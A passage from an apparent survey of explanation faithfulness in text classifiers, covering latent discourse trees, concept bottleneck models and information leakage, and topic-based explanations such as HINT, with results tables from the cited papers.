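The square brackets mean that the two vectors are joined end to end, and V is another learned matrix. Liu and Lapata's paper describes collecting content from both parents and children, although their released code used only parents. Max pooling then builds a document vector by taking the highest value in each position across all sentences, and a last layer predicts the class from that vector.

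The classifier uses only the arc probabilities, so it never selects a single tree. A separate algorithm picks the highest-scoring tree for display. In the example, three trees tie for the highest probability at 0.22 each, so displaying any one of them would leave out most of what the classifier used.

Liu and Lapata called their trees "interpretable and meaningful". In a review of a barbecue restaurant, for instance, most arcs led from a sentence to one that elaborated on it. Adding tree attention between sentences to a model that already had it between words also raised accuracy, from 68.0 to 68.6 percent on Yelp ratings and from 74.6 to 76.5 percent on predicting a member of Congress's vote from a speech. The trees were shallow, which Liu and Lapata attributed to most of the documents being short.

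### Retraining without the tree

Ferracane and colleagues point out that these accuracies came from single training runs. They fixed a bug in the released code and trained each version of the model four times from different random starting weights. Besides Yelp ratings and congressional votes, they chose three tasks that should depend more on discourse: telling very good science articles in the *New York Times* from typical ones, the same task with articles matched by topic, and telling the original sentence order of a *Wall Street Journal* article from a shuffled one. They also trained versions without tree attention between sentences.

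The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across the four runs in brackets. The last column gives the share of trees in which the root was one of the first two or last two sentences and all the remaining sentences attached directly to it.

| Task | With document tree | Without document tree | All sentences on one root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp ratings | 68.23 (0.23) | 68.13 (0.17) | 73% |
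| Congressional votes | 77.81 (1.80) | 81.42 (1.08) | 38% |
| Writing quality | 82.70 (1.36) | 82.80 (0.94) | 42% |
| Writing quality, matched topics | 81.11 (0.95) | 79.25 (0.94) | 14% |
| Sentence order | 94.76 (1.11) | 95.11 (0.42) | 100% |

The document tree helped only with topic-matched writing quality. On congressional votes, it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, or 13 to 14 of the 374 test speeches. Liu and Lapata's gain of 1.9 points on that task could easily have come from chance in a single run, since Ferracane and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.9 points when they ran the original code four times.

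Ferracane and colleagues call the one-root trees "vacuous". The words most typical of root sentences were strong clues to the class, such as "star" and "underwhelmed" on Yelp and "oppose" in the speeches. In the first writing-quality task they included "silicon", "valley" and "venture", so the model had probably learned which topics good writers cover. The researchers therefore added the version with matched topics. The trees seem to have done little more than pick out one telling sentence near the beginning or end of the text.

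### Ways around the tree

The model can do well with a vacuous tree because information can bypass the tree in several ways. The recurrent network mixes information from different sentences before the model builds the tree. Each sentence's updated vector also includes that sentence's own content, even if the sentence has no children in the tree. Max pooling then draws on all the sentences, regardless of their position in the tree.

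Ferracane and colleagues changed some of these parts of the model for topic-matched writing quality, the one task where the tree had helped. Every modified version in the table lacks the recurrent network between sentences. The last row describes trees from an existing RST parser, which was trained on trees drawn by experts.

| Version | Accuracy | Tree height | Sentences without children | One-root trees |
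|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 81.11 | 4.0 | 93% | 14% |
| No recurrent network | 77.80 | 11.5 | 77% | 4% |
| Also no max pooling | 75.57 | 7.4 | 86% | 3% |
| Four extra rounds of updates | 81.71 | 9.6 | 81% | 3% |
| RST parser | – | 25.1 | 57% | 0% |

Removing the recurrent network made the trees much deeper but lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, so the network had been doing work meant for the tree. Replacing max pooling with a sum that weights each sentence by its probability of being the root lowered accuracy further and made the trees shallower again. Extra rounds of updates, which pass content up from grandchildren and deeper descendants, restored accuracy while keeping most of the depth.

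Even these deeper trees did not look like discourse trees. Their arcs spanned 35 percent of the document on average, compared with 6 percent for the RST parser, which mostly links sentences to near neighbours. Huber and Carenini report that the parser scores 68.6 on a standard test where human annotators score 78.7, but errors on that scale could hardly explain so large a difference.

### Sentence trees that follow no known grammar

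Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) had already found something similar within sentences. *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* studied two networks that learn to parse while training only on natural language inference. Both networks build a sentence vector by merging neighbouring words and phrases, and the order of the merges determines the tree.

One network, RL-SPINN, produced almost the same trees in all five training runs, but only because it had learned to add words one at a time from left to right. The other, ST-Gumbel, was more accurate but less consistent. On a scale from 0 to 100, its trees from different runs scored 49.9 for agreement with each other, compared with 32.6 for random trees. They scored 19.0 for agreement with expert-drawn grammatical trees, slightly below the 21.3 for random trees. ST-Gumbel merged the first two words of a sentence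 77 percent of the time, which produced phrases such as "Kings frequently".

Yet ST-Gumbel's best run correctly classified 69.5 percent of MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from varied sources. A network that merged words the same way but learned from conventional parse trees reached 68.1 percent, a similar network with random trees reached 68.0 percent, and an ordinary recurrent network with no tree reached 69.1 percent. Williams and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying explanation for ST-Gumbel's success.

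### A meaningless or unnecessary tree can still have an effect

The experiments support the conclusions that the learned trees are not discourse structure or grammar, and that other models can usually do about as well without them. They do not show that the classifiers ignore their trees.

A tree that makes no linguistic sense can still influence the result. ST-Gumbel computes its sentence vector by merging words in the order its tree prescribes, so merging "Kings" with "frequently" is a step in the computation. If every other sentence of a speech is attached to "I rise in opposition", that sentence's vector includes content from all the others, and choosing another root would give a different document vector. Such a tree can therefore be part of a faithful explanation, just as a wrong sentence label can.

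Retraining without the tree doesn't show whether the original classifier relied on it either, because, as with LOREN, retraining creates a different classifier. The new one may learn to get from the recurrent network what the old one got from the tree. Classifiers with equal accuracy can also make different predictions. On Yelp, the versions with and without the document tree are each wrong on about 32 percent of reviews, so they could in principle disagree on more than 60 percent. On congressional votes, accuracy was lower with the tree, which suggests that the tree had some influence on predictions, although it could also have made training harder. The gain on topic-matched writing quality doesn't show that the displayed trees explain the predictions, because tree attention also adds parameters and another way to mix information between sentences.

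Finding out whether one trained classifier uses its tree would take an intervention on its arc probabilities, which Ferracane and colleagues did not try.

Even a tree that certainly determines the output can be misleading. Corro and Titov (2019), in *Learning Latent Trees with Stochastic Perturbations and Differentiable Dynamic Programming*, tested this with arithmetic expressions such as "[MAX 2 9 4]". The task was to predict how many operands each operation has, which is three in this example. One network built a tree over the symbols, and another received the tree with every symbol replaced by the same vector, so only the tree could carry information. In the correct tree, an operation has an arc to each of its operands and one to the closing bracket, so the second network only has to count the arcs and subtract one.

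In one version, 98.1 percent of the answers were right but only 83.2 percent of the arcs were. Corro and Titov suspect that the first network had solved the problem itself and encoded the answer in the tree. It could have counted the operands and then drawn four arcs from "MAX" to almost any symbols, much as a selector can encode its prediction in the number of words it picks. When they added random noise to the arc scores during training, 99.7 percent of the arcs were right.

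### Later graphs, supervision and constraints

More recent work on documents often replaces trees with graphs, in which a sentence can have any number of links. In *Rethinking Graph-Based Document Classification*, Bugueño and de Melo (2025) train a classifier with attention between sentences, keep its strongest attention weights as links, and train a new classifier on the resulting graph. In their examples, the first and last sentences stand out, as they did among the roots of Ferracane and colleagues' trees.

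*From Global to Local* (Ldallitsakool, Bugueño and de Melo, 2026) compares such learned graphs with a simple one that links each sentence to the next. The best learned graph classified 96.8 percent of BBC news articles correctly, and the simple one 96.5 percent. On a task of detecting extremely partisan news, the figures were 77.8 and 76.3 percent. In both cases the best learned graph had no links removed, so it contained hardly any structure. Learned graphs were more useful on scientific papers averaging 539 sentences, where the best one reached 86.3 percent and the simple one 84.2 percent.

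Ferracane and colleagues suspected that learning real discourse structure would take some supervision, such as expert-drawn trees. *Improved Document Modelling with a Neural Discourse Parser* (2019) takes this approach, feeding vectors from a trained RST parser into a model that predicts how popular an online petition will be. Huber and Carenini use review ratings as supervision, which are easier to obtain. They take the segment scores and attention weights that MILNET learns from these ratings and search for the tree that combines them into a score close to the true rating.

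Suppose the sentences about the dumplings, the wait and the bill score +0.9, −0.8 and −0.6 and have equal weights. Averaging the first two scores, then averaging the result with the bill's score, gives −0.275. Starting with the two complaints instead gives +0.1. Two stars correspond to −0.5, which is closer to −0.275, so the method favors the tree that first joins the sentences about the dumplings and the wait, which are connected by "But".

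Huber and Carenini built trees for about 250,000 reviews in this way and trained a parser on them. On news articles, the parser's trees scored 55.8 for agreement with expert trees, compared with 48.7 for a fixed branching rule and 46.0 for a parser trained on expert trees for home-repair instructions. On the repair instructions, the new parser scored 50.2, slightly below the rule's 50.7. The trees seem to contain some discourse information, but they played no part in MILNET's predictions, because the method builds them afterwards from MILNET's scores and the true rating.

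Other designs constrain the tree or make the output depend on it. In Corro and Titov's system for natural language inference, the later layers receive an approximation of one whole tree, whose arcs cannot cross, instead of separate arc probabilities. This raised accuracy on MultiNLI development data from 68.5 percent with no tree to 73.2 percent. Accuracy was 68.7 percent when the arcs did not have to form a tree, so the constraint helped. But a plain chain linking each word to the next reached 72.3 percent, which is most of the gain.

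Hu, Kong and Tu (2023), in *A Multi-Grained Self-Interpretable Symbolic-Neural Model for Single/Multi-Labeled Text Classification*, go further and derive the class from the tree. A language model that learned to parse without supervision divides a sentence into nested spans, and a small network labels each span with a class, "empty" or "continue". A fixed rule starts with the whole sentence and moves down to smaller spans for as long as it finds "continue". The method was 89.9 percent accurate on sentences from film reviews, about the same as classifying the whole sentence directly.

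In the basic version, once the parser has chosen the spans, each span's label depends only on the words inside it. Hu and colleagues tested this version by adding training examples in which a meaningless string of four symbols determined the class, and the model gave the string the right label every time. But it did poorly on requests with several purposes, such as asking for an address and for directions. An optional component that passes context down the tree helped, but made the labels less local. The rule also stops at the first class it finds on each branch. If the whole sentence already has the label "negative", the labels of the smaller spans have no effect on the output, even if they look sensible.

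## Named concepts as an intermediate layer

The labels discussed so far belong to particular places in a text or to the links between them. A classifier can also score the whole text on a list of named concepts, such as "tasty food", "long wait" and "billing errors", and predict the class from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues introduced this design, called a *concept bottleneck*, in 2020, and most research since then has applied it to images. A bird classifier, for example, might score a photograph on "black wings" and "striped chest" before it names the species.

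A concept bottleneck consists of a *concept encoder*, which turns the text into one score per concept, and a *class predictor*, usually a single linear layer, which turns the scores into a class. The class depends on the text only through these scores, so a user who disagrees with a score can change it and get a new prediction. For a restaurant owner, a high score for "long wait" is more useful than a score of −0.8 on a sentence, which only marks the sentence as a complaint. But the owner can't tell which sentence the "long wait" score came from.

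### A food score that also contains the service

Suppose a classifier has only one concept, "good food", and reviewers give a favourable rating only when both the food and the service were good. The four kinds of review below are equally common.

| Food | Service | Rating | True value of "good food" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | favourable | 1 | 0.9 |
| good | bad | unfavourable | 1 | 0.7 |
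| bad | good | unfavourable | 0 | 0.3 |
| bad | bad | unfavourable | 0 | 0.1 |

Every score is on the right side of 0.5, so the concept encoder is 100 percent accurate. Someone who knew only the true values could predict at most three of the four ratings. But a class predictor that requires a score above 0.8 gets all four right, because the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 reflects the service. This is leakage in the sense of the first section, since the score carries useful information that its name doesn't cover.

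According to the display, the second review is unfavourable because the food scored only 0.7, but the food was good and the waiters were rude. If a user corrects the score to 1, the prediction changes to favourable, so a true correction makes the classifier wrong. Rounding all scores to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in this example, but accuracy would fall to 75 percent.

### Joint, sequential and independent training

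How much a bottleneck leaks depends partly on how developers train it. In *joint* training, they train both components at once with the loss

L = class loss + λ × concept loss

where the concept loss measures how far the scores are from the correct concept values in the training data. The class loss also adjusts the encoder, which can therefore gain by moving 0.9 and 0.7 apart, as long as the concept loss doesn't rise too much.

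In *sequential* training, developers train the encoder on the concept values, then freeze it and train the class predictor on its scores. Training no longer rewards the encoder for leaking, but the class predictor can still use differences between scores that happen to reflect the service. In *independent* training, the class predictor learns from the correct concept values instead of the encoder's scores. If those values are always 0 or 1, it can't learn that 0.7 means bad service.

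Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that joint training gives the most accurate classes, independent training gives the most accurate concepts, and sequential training has the drawbacks of both. On AG News, a collection of short news texts on four topics, their independently trained model classified 86.6 percent of texts correctly, compared with 91.0 percent for a jointly trained model and 90.6 percent for a model with no bottleneck.

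### Text Bottleneck Models and CB-LLM

All three methods need the training texts labelled with concept values, such as whether a review mentions a long wait. Text Bottleneck Models, which Ludan and colleagues proposed in 2023, use a large language model, GPT-4, for this labelling. GPT-4 scores each text on each concept, and a linear layer predicts the class from the scores. Training doesn't adjust GPT-4, so the class loss can't push it to leak extra information into the scores. However, GPT-4 processes the whole review, so complaints about the service may still affect its score for the food.

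The method is also expensive, because it needs GPT-4 for new texts as well. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, point out that the method's developers applied it to only 250 texts per dataset. For DBpedia, which has 560,000 training texts in 14 classes, scoring every text on 476 concepts would take about 267 million queries. Their own system, CB-LLM, avoids nearly all of these queries. They build it in five steps.

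ChatGPT lists the concepts, with one query per class. This gave 208 concepts for SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and 216 for AG News. Each concept belongs to the class for which ChatGPT proposed it.

*Scoring the training texts.* A sentence-embedding model E turns both the concept's name and the text into vectors. The score of text x on concept j is the product of the two:

Sⱼ(x) = E(concept j) · E(x)

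This took about 1.6 hours for the largest datasets. Labelling just 1,000 texts per dataset with a language model took 8.8 hours.

CB-LLM corrects these scores by setting some of them to zero, based on the true class of the text. The corrected scores are the targets for the next step.

*Training the concept layer.* RoBERTa turns the text into an embedding, and another layer turns the embedding into one number per concept. Training adjusts both so that the pattern of these numbers matches the pattern of the targets as closely as possible.

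*Training the output layer.* CB-LLM first sets all negative concept numbers to zero. Sun and colleagues consider them ambiguous, since a negative value for "long wait" could mean either that the review doesn't mention waiting or that it praises quick service. A linear layer then computes the score of each class:

oᵢ = Wᵢ₁A₁ + … + WᵢₖAₖ + bᵢ

Here Aⱼ is the activation of concept j (its value after this step), and Wᵢⱼ is the concept's weight for class i. A penalty during training keeps most weights at or near zero.

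The *contribution* of a concept to a class is its weight times its activation. Suppose that for the class "unfavourable", "long wait" has an activation of 0.6 and a weight of 2, "billing errors" has 0.5 and 1.5, and "tasty food" has 0.3 and −1. The contributions are 1.2, 0.75 and −0.3. These and the constant bᵢ add up exactly to the class's score, so they faithfully explain the last step. However, they don't show whether the number named "long wait" measures long waits.

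### The class label inside the targets

The correction step deserves a closer look because of what it does to the meaning of the concepts. Its rule is

target for concept j = Sⱼ(x) if Sⱼ(x) > 0 and concept j belongs to the true class of x, and 0 otherwise

There is a good reason to correct something. Embedding models make mistakes, and the vector for "slow service" may be rather close to that of a review that praises quick service. But the rule also removes scores that were right. With invented similarities, the two-star review from the first section would get these targets:

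| Concept | Class of the concept | Similarity | Target with two stars | Target with four stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tasty food | favourable | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| friendly staff | favourable | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| long wait | unfavourable | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| billing errors | unfavourable | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The writer called the dumplings superb, so a target of 0 for "tasty food" is wrong. If the same review had come with four stars, every target would be different. To match such targets, the encoder has to predict the class and then give high scores to that class's concepts. Its best prediction for "tasty food" is roughly the similarity multiplied by the probability that the review is favourable.

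The output layer then only has to detect which class's concepts are active. CB-LLM uses sequential training, which normally does not reward the encoder for leaking label information into the concept scores, but here the class label reaches the encoder through the targets. The concept scores could end up much like the phrase labels in LOREN that merely copied the verdict.

The network doesn't receive the true class at test time, so the accuracies themselves are genuine. The last column of the table is for a system modeled on Text Bottleneck Models. For this system, Sun and colleagues used the smaller language model Llama-3-8B to label 1,000 texts per dataset.

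| Data | CB-LLM without correction | CB-LLM with correction | RoBERTa without concepts | Concepts scored by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.9012 | 0.9407 | 0.9462 | 0.9270 |
| Yelp, two classes | 0.9312 | 0.9806 | 0.9778 | 0.9534 |
| AG News | 0.9009 | 0.9453 | 0.9508 | 0.8972 |
| DBpedia | 0.9831 | 0.9928 | 0.9917 | 0.9843 |

Without the correction, CB-LLM is behind the language-model baseline on three of the four datasets, although Sun and colleagues write that it clearly outperforms the baseline even then. The correction accounts for most of CB-LLM's success. Sun and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the correction repairs wrong concept scores. That may be part of the explanation, but accuracy would also rise if the encoder had mainly learned to predict the class and express it through the concepts. Telling the two apart would require labeling the concepts by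 hand in mixed reviews and checking whether "tasty food" is active when an unhappy customer praises the food.

One of their examples suggests the copying is at least incomplete. CB-LLM classified a Yelp review as negative because of high prices, although the customer had loved the lobster tails. When Sun and colleagues switched off the concept "overpriced", the concepts "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" dominated and the prediction became positive, so these two must have been active even when the prediction was negative.

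Switching off the concept "overpriced" changed the prediction from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews. According to a separate inference model, 2,162 of them (79 percent) strongly implied that something was overpriced. The concept therefore influences predictions, and it seems to be mostly about prices. In the other 564 reviews, it may have reflected general dissatisfaction, although the inference model could have missed some complaints about price.

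### What human raters can judge

Sun and colleagues also ran what they call a faithfulness evaluation with crowdworkers. In the first task, workers rated from 1 to 5 how well a concept's name matched the texts with the highest activations for that concept. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and the language-model baseline 2.75, though on SST2 both scored 3.47. In the second task, workers compared two explanations of the same prediction, each a list of the concepts that contributed most, and preferred CB-LLM's more often than the baseline's.

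The second task measures plausibility, since the workers could only judge which explanation sounded better. The first task provides some evidence about what the scores mean, but only at the top of the scale. The leaky score for "good food" would pass it easily, because reviews that score 0.9 do praise the food, and the problem is in the difference between 0.9 and 0.7.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether concepts help people make decisions by asking 363 people to classify ten emails each as legitimate or fraudulent. The classifier used six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request", and was wrong about two of the ten emails. People were right in 76 percent of cases on their own, 81 percent with the classifier's verdict, and 83 percent with the verdict and the concepts. The difference between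 the last two figures was not statistically significant. On the emails the classifier got wrong, however, people who received both the verdict and the concepts were right in 68 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for people who received only the verdict.

Some participants could also change the concepts and get a new verdict. They changed 22 percent of the wrongly detected concepts and 9 percent of the correct ones, but they were no more accurate on the emails where they made changes. In a second study, with photographs of two similar sparrows, accuracy was 88 percent on items where people changed a concept and 79 percent on the others. Bogani and colleagues suspect that changing concepts worked better in this study because a striped chest is easier to verify than time pressure in an email. They trained their classifiers independently, which limits leakage, so users who correct concepts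 in a leaky classifier might do worse.

### Two measures of leakage

Accuracy on concepts can't reveal leakage, as the food example shows, so researchers compare how well the scores and the true concept values predict the class. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, first sort the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. For every ℓ from 1 to k, they train one linear classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. The measure is

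gap(ℓ) = F1 from the scores − F1 from the true values

LEAK = (1 / kZ) × Σ max(gap(ℓ), 0)

where Z is one minus the average F1 from the true values, so that LEAK can be at most 1. Concepts that are nearly irrelevant to the class should predict it badly, and a large gap early in the sequence means that their scores contain something else.

With "good food" as the only concept, predicting a favourable rating whenever the food was good gives an F1 of 0.67, while predicting it from the concept's scores gives an F1 of 1. The gap is 0.33 and Z is also 0.33, so LEAK is 1. This means the score contains all the information about the rating that the concept's true value lacks.

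Debole and colleagues applied the measure only to images. The table compares training the concept encoder on reference annotations with training it on similarity scores from CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. The second method resembles CB-LLM without its correction. Concept quality measures how well the scores separate images with a concept from those without it, and the best value is 1.

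| Images | Source of concept values | Class F1 | Concept quality | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | annotations | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Coloured shapes | similarity | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Celebrity faces | annotations | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Celebrity faces | similarity | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Birds | annotations | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | similarity | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

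On the coloured shapes, the model with similarity scores nearly always recognised a red pill even though its concepts were poor, so its LEAK was high. On the faces, where the class was the person's gender, even the model trained on human annotations leaked a good deal, much of it through the scores for "big lips" and "bald".

The last row shows a limit of LEAK, which is almost zero even though the concepts were bad and the class predictions were about as accurate as with good concepts. The true annotations describe each bird species completely, so they predict the class better than the scores do, and the gap is rarely positive. LEAK only registers leaked information when it outweighs the information the scores have lost. It also misses anything that a linear classifier can't use.

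Moreau and colleagues use a measure from information theory:

task leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the class y, and I is how much knowing the score ĉ or the true value c reduces it. For the four kinds of review, the uncertainty is 0.81 bits. The true value of "good food" removes 0.31 bits and the score removes all 0.81, so the task leakage is 0.62. They measure *inter-concept leakage* in a similar way, as information the scores share with each other beyond the real correlation between the concepts.

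Both measures depend on the reference values. If someone used CB-LLM's corrected targets as the reference, every concept's "true" value would already contain the class label. An encoder that only copied the class onto its concepts would then show hardly any leakage.

### Random strings as concepts

A more drastic check is to replace the concepts with nonsense. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) did this for image classifiers in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, using "concepts" such as "yeoxs" and "mdacdbud". Accuracy on 100 classes of photographs was still over 85 percent, and terms from Roman law also worked.

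This is because many recent bottlenecks consist of two linear layers, one from the image embedding to the concepts and one from the concepts to the classes. Together, two linear layers are equivalent to one, so the classifier can do whatever it would have done without concepts. Suppose an embedding consists of the numbers 3 and 1, and two meaningless concepts are their sum, 4, and their difference, 2. Since (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, the next layer can recover the embedding whatever the concepts are called.

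When Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step to the concept encoder, the choice of concepts does affect accuracy. CB-LLM also has a nonlinear step, which sets negative values to zero between its two layers. But Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that nonlinearity alone isn't always enough to make the choice of concepts matter. If the embeddings vary in only m independent directions, m or more random concepts are enough to reconstruct them, even after some nonlinear steps. Their proof doesn't cover setting negative values to zero, because that destroys information. Still, a two-class sentiment classifier needs very little information from the embedding, and CB-LLM can pass it through 208 concepts.

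Schmalwasser and colleagues, who also worked on images, distinguish random errors in the concept values from systematic ones. Random errors tend to cancel out in training, but an encoder learns consistent ones, such as always marking "sky" and "clouds" together. CB-LLM's correction is also consistent, since it sets every concept of the other classes to zero in every text. It would presumably make even random strings work as concepts, because if a developer assigned half of the strings to each class, favourable and unfavourable reviews would still get different targets.

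### Whether to remove leakage

Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether to remove leakage. Moreau and colleagues want to remove it, and they illustrate the problem with the concept "athletic performance" in a classifier for news articles with images. Early in training, the concept's scores were highest for sports articles, as they should be, but they also separated articles about food, music and technology from one another. Athletic performance is no more relevant to food than to music, so the scores must have been carrying information about the class.

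Their system, f-CBM, adds a version of the task-leakage formula to the loss. It also replaces the linear class predictor with one that learns a separate curve for each concept and class. A linear predictor can only add up weighted scores, and when that isn't enough to predict the class, joint training pushes the encoder to add the missing information to the scores. On the news articles with images, the extra loss term lowered task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18 to 97.97 percent.

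The table shows their results for AG News, which is text only. "Label-free" is a jointly trained relative of CB-LLM. CT-CBM selects the concepts that are easiest to detect and most relevant to the task. It also uses a side path during training and removes it afterward.

| System | Accuracy (percent) | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 86.6 | 0.028 | 0.005 |
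| Label-free | 91.0 | 0.212 | 0.050 |
| CT-CBM | 91.0 | 0.244 | 0.059 |
| f-CBM | 90.6 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

This evidence suggests that leakage in text can be cut to almost nothing with very little downside. f-CBM has the lowest task leakage, but its training penalises nearly the same quantity, so a separate test is more informative. On the articles with images, Moreau and colleagues replaced the predicted concept scores with the correct ones, one after another. Only f-CBM became steadily more accurate, while CT-CBM became less accurate, as the food classifier did when the user corrected its score. However, the "correct" scores came from other embedding models, not from people, so each correction may also have added those models' information about the article.

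*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that removing leakage is often the wrong aim because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If "good food" is the only concept and the rating also depends on the service, a classifier without leakage must misclassify some reviews. The paper therefore recommends what it calls *benign leakage*, where the scores together contain all the information about the class that the concepts leave out, and each score holds the information about its own concept in a separate component. A user can then correct that component without destroying the other information.

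For the food classifier, this would mean storing 1 for the food in one place and the service in a second, unnamed place. To encourage this, the paper adds a loss term for predicting the class after someone has set every concept to its true value, so the class predictor has to learn to respond to corrections.

The evidence comes from photographs of 200 bird species, with only 22 of the 112 available attributes used as concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed numbers classified 73.3 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained model without them. It predicted the concepts just as accurately, and its classifications improved when it received correct concept values. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were the same in the two models, compared with only 2.0 without the extra loss term. The term also made an ordinary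 network respond sensibly to corrections, even when its training included no concept loss.

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. They don't conflict with those of Moreau and colleagues, whose lists of concepts were far more complete. A list of 195 concepts for four kinds of news article leaves little for leakage to add, whereas a list of 22 attributes for 200 birds leaves out a great deal.

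The two sides disagree about the purpose of the explanation. Defenders of leakage argue that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain a prediction whether or not the model leaks, so a user may as well have the more accurate model. This is true when explaining why the bird belongs to its species, but not when explaining why the model named that species. If the predicted class depends only on 22 clean scores, those scores fully explain the prediction, even when it is wrong. If the model also uses 500 unnamed numbers, the scores are only part of the reason, and the display doesn't show how large a part. Similar top weights don't show this either, because hundreds of small contributions can outweigh five large ones.

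The choice therefore depends on the user. A bird-watcher who wants to identify the right species and be able to correct the model should prefer the leaky one. A lender that must state its principal reasons for refusing a loan needs the one that doesn't leak, or at least a measure of how much the unnamed part contributed to each decision.

A designer who keeps a side path can discourage it from carrying information that belongs in the concepts. Sun and colleagues built a version of CB-LLM that generates text, in which unnamed numbers accompany the concepts because no list of concepts could cover everything a text might need. They trained an additional classifier to detect the concepts from the unnamed numbers, and trained the layer that produces these numbers to make the classifier fail. For the four AG News topics, setting a topic by hand then produced a text on that topic in 85 percent of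 cases, compared with 52 percent without this step.

### Concepts that get their names afterwards

Some recent text classifiers don't start from a list of concepts. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) attaches small networks to several layers of a pretrained language model. Each network computes a short list of numbers for every token and multiplies each number by a gate between 0 and 1, which can switch it off for that token. A weighted average over the tokens gives one list per layer. The class predictor receives only these lists, but the language model's layers still pass information to each other without restriction.

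Training uses class labels but no concept labels. Extra loss terms penalize the model for using many of the numbers at once and for letting them duplicate each other. After training, two language models each propose a name for each number from the phrases and texts on which it is most active, and a third chooses between the two names.

The loss in accuracy depends on the task. For 28 emotions in online comments, macro-F1 was 0.459, compared with 0.523 for RoBERTa without the bottleneck. It rose to 0.509 when Ranjbar and colleagues attached the concept networks to a RoBERTa they had trained on the task and then frozen. For toxic comments, F1 on the main label was 0.708, compared with 0.716 for a similar model without concepts. On AG News, the system was 94.4 percent accurate, almost the same as CB-LLM.

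They also tested whether the predictions depend on the concepts. For each comment, they set the ten numbers that most supported the right emotion to zero, and the probability the model gave that emotion fell by 0.283 on average. Removing ten random numbers lowered it by 0.001. But in a control model trained without the extra loss terms, the probability fell more, by 0.371, although that model's numbers were more redundant. Ranjbar and colleagues therefore treat the test as evidence that the model uses the numbers, but not that each number is a meaningful concept.

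Leakage is hard to define for such a system because it means information beyond what a name covers, and these numbers have no names during training. Even if a name fits the texts with the highest values, as in the crowdworkers' first task for CB-LLM, it may miss whatever else the number encodes.

In toxicity detection, this could hide a bias. Ranjbar and colleagues warn that the learned numbers can encode mentions of identity groups. When they replaced such mentions with others, the model's raw toxicity score shifted by 0.448 on average. They then trained a small set of multipliers for the concept numbers, with the rest of the network frozen, and the average shift fell to 0.236, while F1 on the main label fell from 0.708 to 0.698. They did not need to know which numbers encoded identity to do this.

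## Clusters, prototypes and embedding plots

Ranjbar and colleagues named their concepts from the texts on which each number was most active. Many other explanations also depend on which texts a model places close together in its embedding space. They give the user a topic for each sentence, a training example that the text resembles, or a plot in which similar texts form groups. Some classifiers compute their predictions from these topics, examples or groups, while in other cases researchers find them afterwards in a classifier that doesn't use them. The difference is important, although even computing predictions from them guarantees less than it seems to.

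### Topics that only adjust the weights

HINT is the classifier by Yan and colleagues that displays a topic and a sentiment for every sentence of a film review. It computes two vectors for each sentence. The context vector sᵢ comes from a recurrent network with attention over the words. The topic vector zᵢ comes from a separate component, which compresses the sentence into topic probabilities and is trained to reconstruct the sentence from them. An extra loss term penalizes overlap between the reconstruction and the context vector, because the topics are supposed to be independent of the class.

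The sentences then exchange information:

eᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢ · zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ · zₖ)

s′ᵢ = ReLU(Σⱼ eᵢⱼ W sⱼ)

where W is a learned matrix and ReLU sets negative values to zero. HINT averages the updated vectors s′ᵢ and predicts the class from the average. The topics therefore affect the prediction only through the weights eᵢⱼ, and the content comes from the context vectors.

The weights don't give the topics much influence. The product of two lists of probabilities is between 0 and 1, so in each of these sums no sentence can weigh more than about 2.7 times as much as another. Suppose a review has one sentence about food and two about service, and the topic component is certain about all three. If each sentence counts as its own neighbour and we ignore the ReLU step, the food sentence gets 30 percent of the total weight and each service sentence gets 35 percent. Without topics, each would get 33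 percent. When Yan and colleagues trained a version without the exchange between sentences, accuracy fell from 89.11 to 89.00 percent on film reviews and from 95.37 to 94.87 percent on *Guardian* news.

HINT computes the sentiment it displays for a sentence by passing the sentence's context vector through the layer that classifies documents. When HINT predicts a document's label, however, that layer receives only the average of the updated vectors.

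To test faithfulness, Yan and colleagues deleted the words HINT ranked as most important. After 60 deletions, accuracy on film reviews dropped by 4.6 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for VMASK, a classifier that learns to mask unimportant words. HINT's list included topic words such as "screenwriter" and "werewolf". The result suggests that such words matter, but it doesn't show that the topics do, because the words could just as well affect predictions through the context vectors. Three evaluators also rated the explanations' faithfulness from 1 to 5, giving HINT 4.28 and VMASK 4.06. They could only compare the displayed explanation with the predicted label, so they were rating plausibility.

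### Prototypes that determine the prediction

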